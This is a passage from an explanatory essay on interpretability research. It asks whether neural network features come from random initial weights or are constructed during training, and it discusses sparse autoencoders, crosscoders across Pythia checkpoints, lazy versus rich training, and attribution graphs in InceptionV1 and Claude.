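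In the other study, Karvonen and colleagues trained SAEs on models of chess games and found considerably more meaningful structure in the trained models than in models with random weights. Heap and colleagues suspect that language and chess differ in how their concepts appear in the data. Most words are rare, and a rare word often corresponds to a concept, so an SAE that finds sparse structure in text will often find something meaningful. A useful chess concept, such as a fork, in which one piece attacks two others at once, need not be rare or have a symbol of its own. The same knight move can create a fork in one game and not in another. To represent forks, a network has to compute where the other pieces are, and random weights are unlikely to do this.

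Chess is therefore a better test of triggering than ordinary text when the network must compute the feature of interest. Text can provide the same kind of test if the items compared share no words. *Perturbation* (2026) includes such a test on RoBERTa-large, a model that turns text into vectors. The test changes the model and measures how far the effect transfers from one item to another. In seven untrained copies with different random weights, the study compared the patterns of transfer between items that had no tokens in common.

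If the architecture linked certain items, the seven copies should have shown similar patterns. Shuffling the items at random gave a higher average correlation between copies in 72% of trials, so the copies showed no sign of a common pattern. This result only rules out links that recur across random starts, and a single copy could still have accidental links.

The same concern applies to probes on untrained text models. Random weights keep words distinguishable, so a probe can memorise which ones are nouns. A fairer test would use nouns left out of the probe's training data.

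### What the starting weights of a language model provide

Features for individual tokens are the strongest candidates for triggered features in a language model. In the step-0 model, before training begins, "Stark" already has its own vector, and the random layers preserve it. The word's appearance activates that vector even though the model has learned nothing about the word.

Even this case depends partly on language. Before training, developers usually choose the tokens by counting which letter sequences are common in a large collection of text. "Stark" and "lat" are tokens because they are frequent enough in writing. The architecture gives each token its own vector, but the list of tokens comes from that text.

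The case for features in an untrained model is much weaker when they group different words by meaning. At step 0, the vectors for "Paris" and "Rome" are no more alike than those for "Paris" and "spoon". We can still easily find a direction that seems to represent cities. For example, if a model with 512 dimensions gives every word a random vector of length 1, we can add up the vectors for 50 city names. The dot product of this sum with any of the 50 vectors is about 1 on average, because the sum includes that vector. For any other word, the average is 0. Scores typically deviate from these averages by about √(50/512), or 0.31, so if we count every score above 0.5 as a city, we will classify about 95% of words correctly.

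In an untrained model, adding the vectors of 50 cities gives a direction that separates those cities from other words. But the same method works for 50 random words, and it fails on a fifty-first city, which scores about 0, like "spoon", because its vector was not part of the sum. A direction for cities in an untrained model should count as a feature only if it does better than directions for random sets of words and also gives high scores to cities that were not used to find it.

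Trained embeddings pass the first of these tests. In *The Signs Were Always There*, Nalagatla, Evana and Zhang (2026) took 175 concepts, such as animals, emotions and professions, most with 50 hand-picked tokens. They looked only at whether each number in a token's vector was positive or negative. Before any layer had run, the signs in the embeddings of four trained language models distinguished the tokens of every testable concept better than they distinguished random token sets of the same size.

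A model with random layers and trained embeddings is already partly trained. Training has placed related words near each other in the embeddings, and random layers can pass that arrangement on. A semantic latent in the fourth version of Heap and colleagues' experiment could therefore have been learned, so the step-0 version and the version with new embeddings are better evidence of what random weights provide.

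A defender of triggering could reply that random layers might still contain useful computations that only need the right input. A study cited by Heap and colleagues gives this reply some support. Zhong and Andreas (2024) trained only the embeddings of a transformer, leaving the other weights random, and it learned surprisingly capable algorithms. This is a mixed case, because the random layers must have supplied useful computations, but the model gained the complete ability only after training found embeddings that exploited them.

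The evidence also doesn't show whether token features found before training develop into those of the trained model. Only the step 0 model went on to be trained, since the re-randomised versions have new weights that never went through training. As with the face units, finding a "Stark" latent both at step 0 and in the finished model would not show that one grew out of the other. Researchers have to follow the direction through the checkpoints in between to establish that.

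## Following a feature through training

Training could produce a finished feature by selecting something the starting weights already compute and giving it more influence, or by creating a new direction.

### Lazy and rich training

Theorists distinguish two extremes. In lazy training, the weights move so little that the network stays close to a linear expansion around its starting point:

f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ⁰) + (θ₁ − θ₁⁰)g₁(x) + (θ₂ − θ₂⁰)g₂(x) + …

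For any input, a small change to one of a network's weights changes the output at a certain rate. If the weights stay close to their starting values during training, those values effectively fix the rates, and training only sets how much of each one to add to the network's initial output. In rich training, the weights move far enough to change the rates too, and hidden units can start responding to something new.

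A network with a single hidden unit and no ReLU shows the difference. The unit computes w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ from two inputs, and the output is that sum multiplied by a third weight, a. Let w₁ and a both start at s, and w₂ at 0. The output is then s²x₁, which doesn't depend on x₂. If the network is now trained to output s²x₁ + x₂, it has to reach aw₁ = s² and aw₂ = 1, so w₂/w₁ must end up at 1/s².

| Starting size s | Final w₂/w₁ | Turn in the unit's direction | Coefficient of x₂ according to the expansion (true value 1) |
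|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.01 | 0.6° | 1.0 |
| 0.1 | 100 | 89.4° | 0.1 |

With large starting weights, the unit remains a detector of x₁, and the linear expansion describes the result almost exactly. With small starting weights, the same unit becomes a detector of x₂, and the expansion fails. Both networks learn the task perfectly, so we could not tell from performance which had happened.

In real networks too, rich training typically emerges when the initial weights are small, according to *From Lazy to Rich* (2024). *Get rich quick* (2024) reports that, in nonlinear networks, an imbalance in weight size between layers can also lead to either kind of training. *Six Lectures on Linearized Neural Networks* (2023) notes that the linear theory describes the behaviour of real networks in some settings, but that linearised networks are significantly less powerful than fully trained ones.

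The loss of power is clear when a network has to judge whether two symbols are the same. One solution is a unit that gives the two symbols opposite weights. It computes **w** · (**s**₁ − **s**₂), which is zero for any matching pair, including symbols that were not in the training data. In *Learning richness modulates equality reasoning in neural networks* (2025), richly trained networks developed such weights and reached the best achievable accuracy after training on enough symbols. Lazy networks did not develop them, because their hidden weights hardly changed. They could still succeed by using statistical differences between same and different pairs, but needed far more data.

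Lazy training is the best case for the triggered account, because the starting weights provide every function the network later uses. But as the symbol task shows, a network trained this way can also answer correctly without ever having the feature we would expect to produce those answers.

### Subnetworks in random weights

The closest machine counterpart to triggering is a network whose weights never change. *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?* (2019) started from a large image network with random weights and searched for connections to cut, leaving the others at their random values. The remaining subnetwork was smaller than a ResNet-34, a standard image classifier, but matched the accuracy of one trained on ImageNet. As the random networks got wider and deeper, the accuracy of their best subnetworks approached that of networks with learned weights.

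Shen, Yao and colleagues (2021), in *What's Hidden in a One-layer Randomly Weighted Transformer?*, did something similar for translation. They generated all the layers of a transformer from one random table of weights by cutting different connections in each layer. The resulting subnetworks had BLEU scores of 29.45 and 17.29 on two standard tests (BLEU measures overlap with human translations). With word embeddings taken from a trained model, the scores rose to 34.14 and 25.24, which were 98% and 92% of what the fully trained transformers used for comparison scored.

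The search uses training examples from the task, and its choices can carry a great deal of information, so we can't conclude that the abilities were in the random weights all along. Suppose a unit receives four copies of the same signal, with random weights of 0.9, −0.4, 0.3 and −0.7. Keeping the first two gives a total weight of 0.5, and keeping the last two gives −0.4. Twenty such weights offer over a million combinations, so the search can usually get close to the total the task requires. A network with a million weights offers a million yes-or-no choices, which can carry up to a million bits.

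On Rule and Piantadosi's measure, these random networks therefore possess much less of the finished ability than one might infer from their unchanged weights. The same weights also contain subnetworks for many other tasks. The results show that selection alone can produce a capable network, but not that ordinary training works this way, since ordinary training can change the weights.

### One dictionary for many checkpoints

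To see what ordinary training does, researchers need to recognise the same feature at different checkpoints. Separate SAEs are poorly suited to this because even two SAEs trained on the same activations learn partly different latents. A crosscoder avoids the problem by learning one dictionary for all the checkpoints together. If **x**_c is the activation vector that checkpoint c produces for a token, the crosscoder computes

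**z** = ReLU(Σ_c W_enc,c **x**_c + **b**_enc)

**x̂**_c = W_dec,c **z** + **b**_dec,c

The latent activations **z** are the same for every checkpoint, but each checkpoint has its own decoder. Latent i therefore has one direction per checkpoint, **d**_i,c, whose length can vary. Training minimises

Σ_c ‖**x**_c − **x̂**_c‖² + λ Σ_c Σ_i z_i‖**d**_i,c‖

The length ‖**d**_i,c‖, called the decoder norm, indicates how strongly the feature is present at checkpoint c. Suppose a latent has an activation of 2 on plural nouns. If plural nouns add a vector of length 3 to the model's activations at a late checkpoint, a decoder norm of 1.5 reproduces that length. If they add nothing at an early checkpoint, the best decoder norm for that checkpoint is 0. A norm of 0.5 would add a vector of length 1 to the reconstruction, raising its error by 1 and the penalty by λ.

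In *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025) checked this interpretation in Pythia-160M. At each checkpoint, they trained linear probes to predict from the activations whether a given latent was active. Larger decoder norms went with lower probe error, with an average correlation of −0.867. The norm is therefore a good guide to whether a linear probe can read the feature, but not to whether the model uses it.

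A crosscoder matches features by the tokens on which they are active. It doesn't require their directions to match, so a single latent can have completely different decoder directions at step 0 and at the end of training. To test the triggered account, which predicts that a feature keeps the same direction throughout, we have to compare the decoder directions as well as their norms.

### Features that fade and features that form

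Ge and colleagues trained crosscoders on 32 checkpoints of Pythia-160M and Pythia-6.9B, from step 0 to the end of training at step 143,000. In the middle layers, most features followed one of two patterns. Initialization features were present at step 0, dropped sharply and recovered around step 128, then gradually faded. Emergent features began to form around step 1,000 and peaked at various later points.

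The initialization features confirm, with a different method, that SAEs find real structure in untrained language models. But triggered features should persist or grow stronger, and in the middle layers the initialization features tended to fade. In the first two layers of Pythia-160M, however, most features existed from the start. Ge and colleagues connect this with early layers' tendency to represent single tokens, which fits the view that token features are the best candidates for triggered features.

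Emergent features usually lasted. Most had a decoder norm above 0.3 at more than 60% of the checkpoints. That is close to the maximum for a feature that formed at step 1,000, because only 21 of the 32 checkpoints (66%) come from that step or later.

The directions of these features also changed sharply, and on average a feature's direction before step 1,000 was almost perpendicular to its direction afterwards. It then turned more slowly, and at the end of training it was still noticeably similar to its direction just after step 1,000. This looks like rich training, with new directions replacing old ones.

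One reason to be careful with this result is that the average includes emergent features, whose decoder norms were small before step 1,000, so their early directions may be mostly noise. A right angle between two checkpoints also doesn't prove a sudden break, because nearly 500 steps separate the checkpoints on either side of the turning point. A direction that turned by a fifth of a degree at each step would cover 90° in 450 steps. A rotation shared by the whole activation space would also turn every feature without changing how the features relate to each other.

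Another measurement supports the idea that training makes room for new features. Ge and colleagues estimated how much of the layer's space each feature takes up:

D_i = ‖**d**_i‖² / Σ_j (**u**_i · **d**_j)²

Here **u**_i is **d**_i scaled to length 1, and the sum includes feature i itself. A feature perpendicular to all the others has D = 1. In the pentagon from Elhage and colleagues' toy model, each of the five features has D = 2/5, so the total is 2, the number of dimensions. In Pythia-160M, the total fell and then rose around the turning point, eventually reaching about 70% of the layer's dimensions. Ge and colleagues interpret the fall as the initialization features being compressed to make room for the emergent ones.

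The model was already improving rapidly before the turning point. Ge and colleagues found that its predictions were approaching the frequencies of single tokens and pairs of neighbouring tokens in the training text. During this period, the training loss came close to the lowest value possible using those frequencies alone. A fall in the loss is therefore a poor way to tell when a feature formed.

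The crosscoder can also misdate a feature by splitting it into several latents. Ge and colleagues found three latents that all responded to long passages of repeated text, but at different stages of training, each appearing as another vanished. Someone who tracked only one of them would conclude that the feature had suddenly formed and later disappeared. There were three similar latents in a dictionary of 6,144 and eight in a dictionary of 98,304, although nearly every checkpoint after step 2,000 used only one of them at a time. Such splitting was rare and mostly affected latents that are active very often. Researchers can look for it by checking whether a new latent points in nearly the same direction as one that has just faded.

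### When a feature begins to matter

A feature may be present for a long time before it affects what the model does. Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, measured the effect separately, using pairs of sentences that differ only in whether the verb agrees with its subject. After "The octopi", for example, the model should give "have" a higher probability than "has". Pythia-1B's accuracy on such pairs rose from about 50%, which is chance, to above 90% between 128 million and 4 billion training tokens. Pythia models train on about 2 million tokens per step, so this is roughly steps 64 to 2,000, which include the turning point Ge and colleagues found.

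Bayazit and colleagues trained crosscoders with 16,384 latents on the model's middle layer. To measure a latent's effect, they started from the quantity

m = log p(wrong verb) − log p(correct verb)

The latent's indirect effect (IE) is m with the latent set to zero, minus m's ordinary value. Suppose the model gives "have" a probability of 0.6 and "has" 0.2. Then m = ln(0.2/0.6), or −1.10. If setting the latent to zero makes both probabilities 0.4, m becomes 0, so the IE is 1.10. A positive IE means the latent was helping the model choose the correct verb.

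The relative indirect effect expresses how a latent's effect is divided between checkpoints. For checkpoints at 1, 4 and 286 billion tokens, the share at checkpoint c is

RelIE_c = |IE_c| / (|IE_1B| + |IE_4B| + |IE_286B|)

These are the shares for four latents in Pythia-1B:

| What the latent responds to | 1 billion | 4 billion | 286 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| The fragment "-ans", as in "vans" | 0.53 | 0.33 | 0.15 |
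| Plural nouns for people, such as "scientists" | 0.02 | 0.68 | 0.30 |
| Nouns formed from verbs, such as "reactions" | 0.00 | 0.18 | 0.82 |
| The fragment "man", as in "man" and "manned" | 0.52 | 0.01 | 0.46 |

The shares for "-ans" are consistent with effects of 0.107, 0.066 and 0.030, which add up to 0.203 and make the first share 0.107/0.203, or 0.53. So the "-ans" latent had about three and a half times as much effect at 1 billion tokens as at the end of training. Presumably it helped because many words ending in "-ans" are plural. The latent for nouns formed from verbs had almost no effect at 1 billion tokens, and its effect was about four and a half times as large at 286 billion as at 4 billion. So between those last two checkpoints, the model was replacing some of the features behind its answers while its accuracy hardly changed.

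The formula would give the "-ans" latent the same shares if all its effects were ten times as large, so we can't use shares to compare the importance of two latents. Because the formula uses absolute values, a latent that helped early in training and did harm later could have the same shares as one that always helped. A low share doesn't mean that the feature was missing. The latent for "man" had almost no effect at 4 billion tokens, but the model may still have represented the fragment and relied on other latents to choose the verb.

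Bayazit and colleagues estimated the effects from gradients, then tested the estimates by ablating important latents one at a time. On sentences with a distracting noun between subject and verb, they compared the checkpoints at 128 million and 1 billion tokens. The relative indirect effect had a rank correlation of 0.934 with the ablation results, while the relative decoder norm had one of only 0.316. We would expect the indirect effect to do better, because it is designed to estimate the effect of ablation. The decoder norm's low correlation is more informative, because it shows that a feature's strength at a checkpoint can be a poor guide to its importance for a task.

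These crosscoders do not include step 0. The earliest Pythia checkpoint they use comes after 128 million tokens of training, and the crosscoder with the four latents above starts at 1 billion. When a latent is present at the first checkpoint, we can't tell whether it came from the starting weights or from early training.

We can still make a good guess about where some latents came from. In BLOOM-1B, a multilingual model, one latent responds to relative pronouns in several languages, including "who" and "que". It mattered about equally after 6, 55 and 341 billion tokens of training. Random starting weights are very unlikely to have grouped these words together, but they could already have distinguished the fragment "-ans".

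### A lag in the output matrix

Accuracy and indirect effects both depend on the model's outputs, and the model also has to learn the last step in producing them. A language model's output matrix, or readout, has one row of weights for each token. The model scores token v by taking the dot product of its final activation vector **h** and row **w**_v. The score can improve because **h** changes, **w**_v changes, or both change.

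For example, let **h** be (1, 2) after a plural subject and (1, −2) after a singular one. If the row for "are" minus the row for "is" equals (−0.5, 0), the difference in scores is −0.5 in both cases, so the model always scores "is" higher. If training changes the row difference to (0, 1), the difference in scores becomes 2 after a plural subject and −2 after a singular one, so the model always scores the correct verb higher. The activations do not change, and a probe could read the subject's number from them both before and after training.

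In *Learning to Read Out*, He, Shen and colleagues (2026) found that by step 512 of Pythia-6.9B's training, a probe on the final activations could tell almost perfectly whether a subject was singular or plural, while the model's choice between verb forms was still at chance. Substituting the readout from any other intermediate checkpoint did not improve that choice. They tested the probe on nouns left out of its training data. Probes on the prompt tokens alone and on random numbers stayed near chance.

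They also fitted a crosscoder to the rows of the readout. In all three Pythia models they tested, the rows reorganised most between about step 512 and step 1,600, the first 0.4–1.1% of training. In Pythia-160M, He and colleagues trained probes to recognise 35 broad categories of words, such as nouns for animals, from the words' rows. Median accuracy rose from 0.499 (chance) at the start to 0.874 at the end, so these categories also came from training. All 35 became readable by step 1,000.

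Swapping readouts gave less clear evidence about subject-verb agreement. At step 1,000, Pythia-1B chose the correct verb 80% of the time with its own readout and 92.5% with the final one. But accuracy fell to 56.6% when He and colleagues rotated the final readout to match the earlier one as closely as possible. The gain therefore depended on the final readout's orientation in activation space, so we can't attribute it simply to a better arrangement of the words.

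To test whether the readout's learning speed affects its timing, He and colleagues trained small models from the same starting weights and changed only the readout's learning rate. The median readout feature peaked at step 128 with a quarter of the usual rate, step 64 with the usual rate, and step 32 with four times the usual rate. The slowest readout also took longest to express what a probe could already read from the activations, although the models' final losses were nearly equal. They ran each setting only once, on models with 31 million weights, so the size of the effect in larger models is unknown.

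This lag makes the dates from Bayazit and colleagues' study harder to interpret. Their checkpoint at 1 billion tokens is close to step 512, when the readout was only beginning to reorganise. The latent for nouns formed from verbs had no measurable effect at that checkpoint, but the feature could have existed before the readout could use it. The readout is less likely to explain the latent's growth between 4 and 286 billion tokens, because most of the reorganisation was over by then. Decoder norms avoid the problem because they come directly from the middle layer's activations.

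The gap offers limited support for triggering. Some features are present before the behaviour they support, but a feature that a probe can read at step 512 may not have been readable at step 0. He and colleagues therefore recommend reporting a probe's accuracy at initialization alongside its later accuracy.

### Order of appearance and dependence

Knowing accurately when a feature appeared in training does not show what it was built from. Ge and colleagues followed the latents that Pythia-160M uses for subject-verb agreement in sentences such as "The teachers near the desk are", where the model has to connect "are" with "teachers" and ignore "desk". Latents for plural nouns appeared first. A latent that marks compound subjects and phrases such as "near the desk" appeared next, followed by latents that detect where such a phrase ends. Across the tasks they tested, ablating a few dozen of the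 most important latents was enough to disrupt performance.

The constructed account predicts this order, with simple features first, and more complex features generally peaked later in training. But all these latents come from the same layer and are computed side by side, so the latent for the end of a phrase cannot take the plural-noun latent as its input. Both might depend on features in earlier layers, or the one that appears later in training might be rarer in the training text and take longer to learn.

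The order in which features form during training can rule out some explanations of how they developed. If one feature forms at step 1,000 and another at step 10,000, the first cannot have developed out of the second. To show that the second was built from the first, researchers have to find the connection between them in the network's layers and test what happens when they break it.

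## Following a feature through the layers

In the best cases, researchers have read from a network's weights which simpler features a unit combines and how. These cases are the strongest evidence that training constructs features.

### Edge detectors

A unit in the first layer of an image network receives only pixels as input. Suppose a unit covers four pixels in a row, each with a brightness from 0 (black) to 1 (white), and has weights of (1, 1, −1, −1). On a plain white strip, its weighted sum is 1 + 1 − 1 − 1 = 0. On a strip that is white on the left and black on the right, the sum is 2. On the reverse, it is −2, which the ReLU turns into 0. The unit detects edges whose bright side is on the left.

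Convolutional networks usually develop first-layer units like this when they train on photographs, each responding to edges at a particular angle. In 1996, Bruno Olshausen and David Field gave a reason to expect such detectors. Without training a classifier, they searched for a set of small patterns that could rebuild patches of natural photographs using only a few for each patch. A sparse autoencoder has the same goal but works on activations instead of pixels. Most of the patterns Olshausen and Field found were short edges and bars at various positions, angles and widths, much like the patterns that excite certain cells in the visual cortex. An outline that crosses a patch changes many pixels at once, and a single edge pattern can account for all of them.

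These edge detectors formed without labels or words, so edge detectors don't need language. They are also the clearest example of a feature that comes early in processing but is still learned. They support the constructed account's claim that training forms features, but not its claim that training can combine simpler features into new ones, because they are formed from pixels.

### Curves and cars in InceptionV1

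Olah and colleagues found that a curve detector in InceptionV1 has positive weights from units that detect lines and rougher curves aligned with its own curve at each point, and negative weights from units that detect curves bending the opposite way. To test this reading, they set a curve detector's weights by hand in the same pattern, and it behaved much like the trained ones. This is a good test because if they had misunderstood how the network detects curves, the hand-built unit probably wouldn't have worked.

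The car unit combines features for windows, car bodies and wheels. The weights in this table are invented, but their arrangement matches what the researchers found.

| Feature in the previous layer | Weight in the top half of the patch | Weight in the bottom half |
|---|---|---|
| Windows | +1 | −1 |
| Car body | 0 | +1 |
| Wheels | −1 | +1 |

Let each feature have an activation of 1 where it is present and 0 elsewhere, and let the unit add a constant of −1.5.

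| What the patch shows | Total | Activation |
|---|---|---|
| Car | 1 + 1 + 1 − 1.5 = 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Car with its wheels hidden by grass | 1 + 1 − 1.5 = 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Bicycle | 1 − 1.5 = −0.5 | 0 |
| Office block with windows in both halves | 1 − 1 − 1.5 = −1.5 | 0 |
| Upside-down car | 0 − 1 − 1 − 1.5 = −3.5 | 0 |

No single part is enough to activate the unit, and the parts have to be in the right places. The negative weights keep it from activating when there are windows everywhere.

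The researchers based the labels "windows", "car body" and "wheels" on feature visualization and on photographs that strongly excited each unit. They read the connections and positions from the weights. The labels are less secure, given what Geirhos and colleagues found about feature visualizations. If the wheel unit also responds to dinner plates, the connections and positions are still correct, but "wheels at the bottom" is an incomplete description of what the car unit detects.

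Training is much more likely than random weights to have produced this arrangement, though the unit may have started with a slight preference that training then strengthened. In the invented example, five weights need the right sign, and one random unit in 32 would have all five. But a real unit in that part of InceptionV1 takes input from hundreds of others at several positions each, and those would already have to detect windows and wheels.

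### Reading a small network in full

Adler, Alistarh and Shavit (2025), in *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation*, studied networks small enough for them to watch the arrangement form. They trained the networks on logical formulas, such as "x₃ and x₆, or x₂ and x₄", whose inputs are 0 or 1. A unit can compute "x₃ and x₆" as

ReLU(x₃ + x₆ − 1)

which is 1 if both inputs are 1 and 0 otherwise. The trained networks computed each such feature on a group of units at once. Both of its inputs had positive weights to the same group, and the groups for different features overlapped only slightly.

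For some of these tasks, Adler and colleagues could recover the groups, and therefore the formula, from the signs of the weights, without using activations, visualizations or a learned dictionary. The shared groups were far more common than chance would explain, and they formed gradually from random weights during training.

This is unusually complete evidence for construction because the researchers knew the components, could see how the network combined them, and saw the combination develop from a random start. But the setup was simple, since most of the networks had a single hidden layer and the researchers chose the formulas themselves, so they knew in advance which features to look for.

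### How much computation a feature needs

Nobody can trace thousands of features weight by weight in a large network, so in *Understanding Visual Feature Reliance through the Lens of Complexity*, Fel, Béthune and colleagues (2024) measured how much processing each feature requires. They trained the image classifier ResNet50 on ImageNet and used a learned dictionary to split the activations of its second-to-last layer into 10,000 directions, about five times the number of units in that layer.

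Ordinary measures of information are no help here. Every layer computes its activations from the image, so a later layer can't contain anything about the image that the pixels lacked. What changes is how easy the information is to read. An encrypted photograph still contains the whole picture, but a simple classifier can do nothing with it. Fel and colleagues therefore used V-information, which measures how much a decoder of limited ability can find out. Their decoder was a linear probe. If I_ℓ is the V-information about a feature that the probe extracts from layer ℓ, and the network has n layers, the feature's complexity is

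K = 1 − (I₁ + I₂ + … + I_n)/n

Suppose a network has four layers, and an I of 1 means that a feature can be read perfectly from a layer. A feature for green grass might have values of 0.9, 0.9, 1 and 1. The average is 0.95, so its complexity is 0.05. A feature for insect legs with values of 0, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9 has an average of 0.3 and a complexity of 0.7.

The simplest features in ResNet50 responded to colours such as those of grass and sky, to lines, to blurred backgrounds and to watermarks. Many features of medium complexity responded to parts of people, although ImageNet has no class for people. The most complex included features for ears, whiskers, insect legs and curves. The curves are surprising because InceptionV1 has curve detectors in one of its earlier layers. The two networks may differ, or a direction near the output labelled "curves" may respond to more than curves.

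Complex features also tended to form later in training. Fel and colleagues took the 10,000 features of the finished network and checked how well a linear probe could read each one from the same layer after every earlier epoch (one pass through the training images). A feature's complexity correlated with how late it became readable, at close to 0.5. The constructed account predicts this, but the correlation leaves about three quarters of the variation in timing unexplained. The comparison also starts after training has begun. A colour that a linear probe can read straight from the pixels would probably be readable in an untrained network too, and its origin needs little explanation.

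### Features that bypass later layers

Like a transformer, ResNet50 keeps a running sum. If f_ℓ is the vector that enters a block of layers and g_ℓ is the calculation the block performs, the next vector is

f_ℓ₊₁ = f_ℓ + g_ℓ(f_ℓ)

The first term carries the old vector forward unchanged, and the second adds something new. Fel and colleagues compared both terms with the final values of the 100 simplest and the 100 most complex features. The first term contained nearly all the information about the simple features from about the third block on. For the complex features, both terms came to resemble the final values gradually, block by block. This fits the idea that later blocks build the complex features, but the comparison only measured similarity, without interventions, so it doesn't identify the parts they are built from.

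The layer where a feature becomes readable can also change during training. The features that contributed most to ResNet50's decisions were no simpler than the others after the first epoch, but they were simpler by the end, and the average complexity of the most important 1% had fallen. Fel and colleagues compare this to sedimentation, with important features settling into earlier layers. If they are right, a feature that first needed most of the network might later need only a few layers, and someone who examined only the finished network would underestimate what it took to build the feature. However, the researchers extracted a new set of features at each epoch, so the most important 1% may have been different features each time.

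The measure also assumes that each layer makes a feature as easy as possible for a linear probe to read. A layer might instead prepare the feature in a form that only later layers can use, which would make K too high. Fel and colleagues concede that the assumption fails early in training, when the important features appeared most complex.

### Transcoders and attribution graphs

Language models are harder to trace than InceptionV1. Each layer of a transformer has an attention step, which moves information between words, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which transforms the vector at each word separately. Many MLP units are polysemantic, so a weight between two of them often has no clear meaning.

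A transcoder is a way around this. It resembles a sparse autoencoder, but it reads the input of an MLP and predicts the MLP's output, using only a few active latents. Researchers can then substitute it for the MLP and trace connections between latents. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic used a cross-layer version, in which a latent reads from one layer and can write to that layer's MLP output and all later ones. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, define it by

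**a**^ℓ = JumpReLU(W_enc^ℓ **x**^ℓ)

**ŷ**^ℓ = W_dec^(1→ℓ) **a**¹ + W_dec^(2→ℓ) **a**² + … + W_dec^(ℓ→ℓ) **a**^ℓ

Here **x**^ℓ is the running sum at layer ℓ, **a**^ℓ holds the activations of the latents that read from it, and **ŷ**^ℓ is the predicted output of that layer's MLP. JumpReLU sets every value below a threshold to zero and leaves the rest unchanged.

An attribution graph shows how the latents affect each other and the output on one particular prompt. The contribution of a source latent s to a target latent t is

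A_s→t = a_s × w_s→t

where a_s is the activation of s and w_s→t is the total weight of the direct paths between them. The contributions to a latent add up to its input before the threshold. If a latent for Texas receives 2.4 from a latent for Dallas, 0.5 from one for "state" and −0.3 from everything else, its input is 2.6, and Dallas is the main reason it is active.

The contributions add up like this only if the rest of the calculation is linear. Ameisen and colleagues therefore record where attention moved information on the prompt and how much the model rescaled its vectors, then hold both fixed. They also add "error nodes" that contain whatever the transcoder failed to predict. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) notes that the resulting model reproduces the original exactly on the prompt because of these nodes.

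### From Dallas to Austin

The companion paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from 2024, using 30 million latents. One prompt was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin". It could work out that Dallas is in Texas and then recall the capital of Texas, or it could have memorised a link between Dallas and Austin.

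In the graph, latents for Dallas activated latents for Texas, which combined with latents for "say a capital" to activate latents that make the model say "Austin". The Dallas latents also connected directly to the Austin latents.

A graph describes the substitute model, so Lindsey and colleagues tested the chain in Claude itself. They fixed their labels and groupings before the tests. When they suppressed the Dallas latents, the Texas latents weakened, the "say a capital" latents hardly changed, and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the "say a capital" latents, the model stopped naming capitals.

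To test the intermediate step most directly, they ran the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas and noted which latents represented California. Then they returned to the Dallas prompt, suppressed the Texas latents and activated the California ones. The model answered "Sacramento". The prompt still contained "Dallas", so a memorised link between Dallas and Austin can't have been the only thing determining the answer.

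This is good evidence that the model passes through a representation of Texas, but it covers only one run of a trained network. In that run, the word "Dallas" activated Texas latents that already existed. The connection between Dallas and Texas must have come from training, since random weights contain no geography, but the graph doesn't show how the Texas latents formed.

Another case in the paper comes closer to that question. The researchers found latents for harmful requests that take input from many latents for particular kinds of harmful content. The particular latents are active mainly in the sort of text used for the model's initial training, while the general ones are active mainly in conversations between a human and an assistant, the format of its later fine-tuning. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning built the general feature from existing ones. The connections support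 this, but the researchers infer the timing from where the latents are active. Comparing checkpoints from before and after fine-tuning would test it directly.

Lindsey and colleagues say that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that their published examples are successes. One cause of failure is that the graphs take attention as given and don't explain it. When Claude chose "(B) 1945" as the year in which the Second World War ended, the graph traced the answer to a latent for text that follows "(b)". It didn't show how the model identified 1945 as correct, because that step happened through attention.

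### Carried forward or built?

A feature present in a late layer may have been there since an early one. If the strength of "Copenhagen" is 3.8 when the vector enters a layer and 4.0 when it leaves, the layer contributed only 0.2. A probe would detect the feature at both points. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) points out that a separate transcoder for each layer would tend to learn the feature again. The graph would then show a chain of latents for one persistent feature.

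In an example from Ameisen and colleagues, transcoders trained separately for each layer produced a path of seven Copenhagen latents in a row on the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:". The cross-layer transcoder replaced them all with latents in the first layer. It would be a serious mistake to read the longer path as seven stages of construction.

The shorter path can also mislead. In the separate transcoders, some Copenhagen latents activated a Denmark latent, and they then strengthened each other through later layers. The cross-layer graph doesn't show this interaction. If it also happens in the original model, later layers do more than carry information about Copenhagen forward.

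Comparing what a layer reads with what it writes can help distinguish amplification from new computation. A layer that adds more of the direction it reads is amplifying the feature, while one that writes a nearly perpendicular direction has computed something new. The Dallas example passes a causal version of this check, because researchers could change the model's representation of Texas while leaving Dallas in place.

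A crosscoder that covers several layers gives each latent a direction in every layer. But *fmxcoders* (2026) reports that only one or two layers effectively drive the typical latent in a standard crosscoder, even though that latent's decoder norms are spread evenly across layers. An even spread therefore doesn't prove that a feature persists. Latents that did depend on many layers tended to track concepts such as US states, while the others mostly tracked surface patterns such as digits.

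### A substitute with a different method

A more serious objection is that a transcoder can predict the right output through a computation the original model doesn't use. Ameisen and colleagues tested substitutes for an 18-layer model on prompts selected to leave out the easiest cases. Without error nodes, even the best substitute predicted the same next word as the model only about 50% of the time. *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (2026) found that substitution in image transformers worked well in late layers but degraded performance when it covered every layer and every image patch.

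Error nodes remove the mismatch between the substitute model and the original on a given prompt, but they don't explain it. On one scrambled request for malware, almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, and the researchers couldn't trace where Claude's refusal came from. Even with error nodes added, the substitute may not respond to a change as the original does. One layer after an intervention, the effects in the two models had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, and the differences grew over later layers.

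*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) shows how a cross-layer transcoder can leave out a real step. The researchers set the weights of a two-layer network by hand so that it checks whether a differs from b and c differs from d, where each input is +1 or −1. The first layer computes

e = ReLU(a − b − 1), f = ReLU(b − a − 1), g = ReLU(c − d − 1), h = ReLU(d − c − 1)

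If a is 1 and b is −1, then e is 1 and f is 0. If a and b are equal, e and f are both 0. The second layer computes ReLU(e + f + g + h − 1), which is 1 only if the two inputs in each pair differ.

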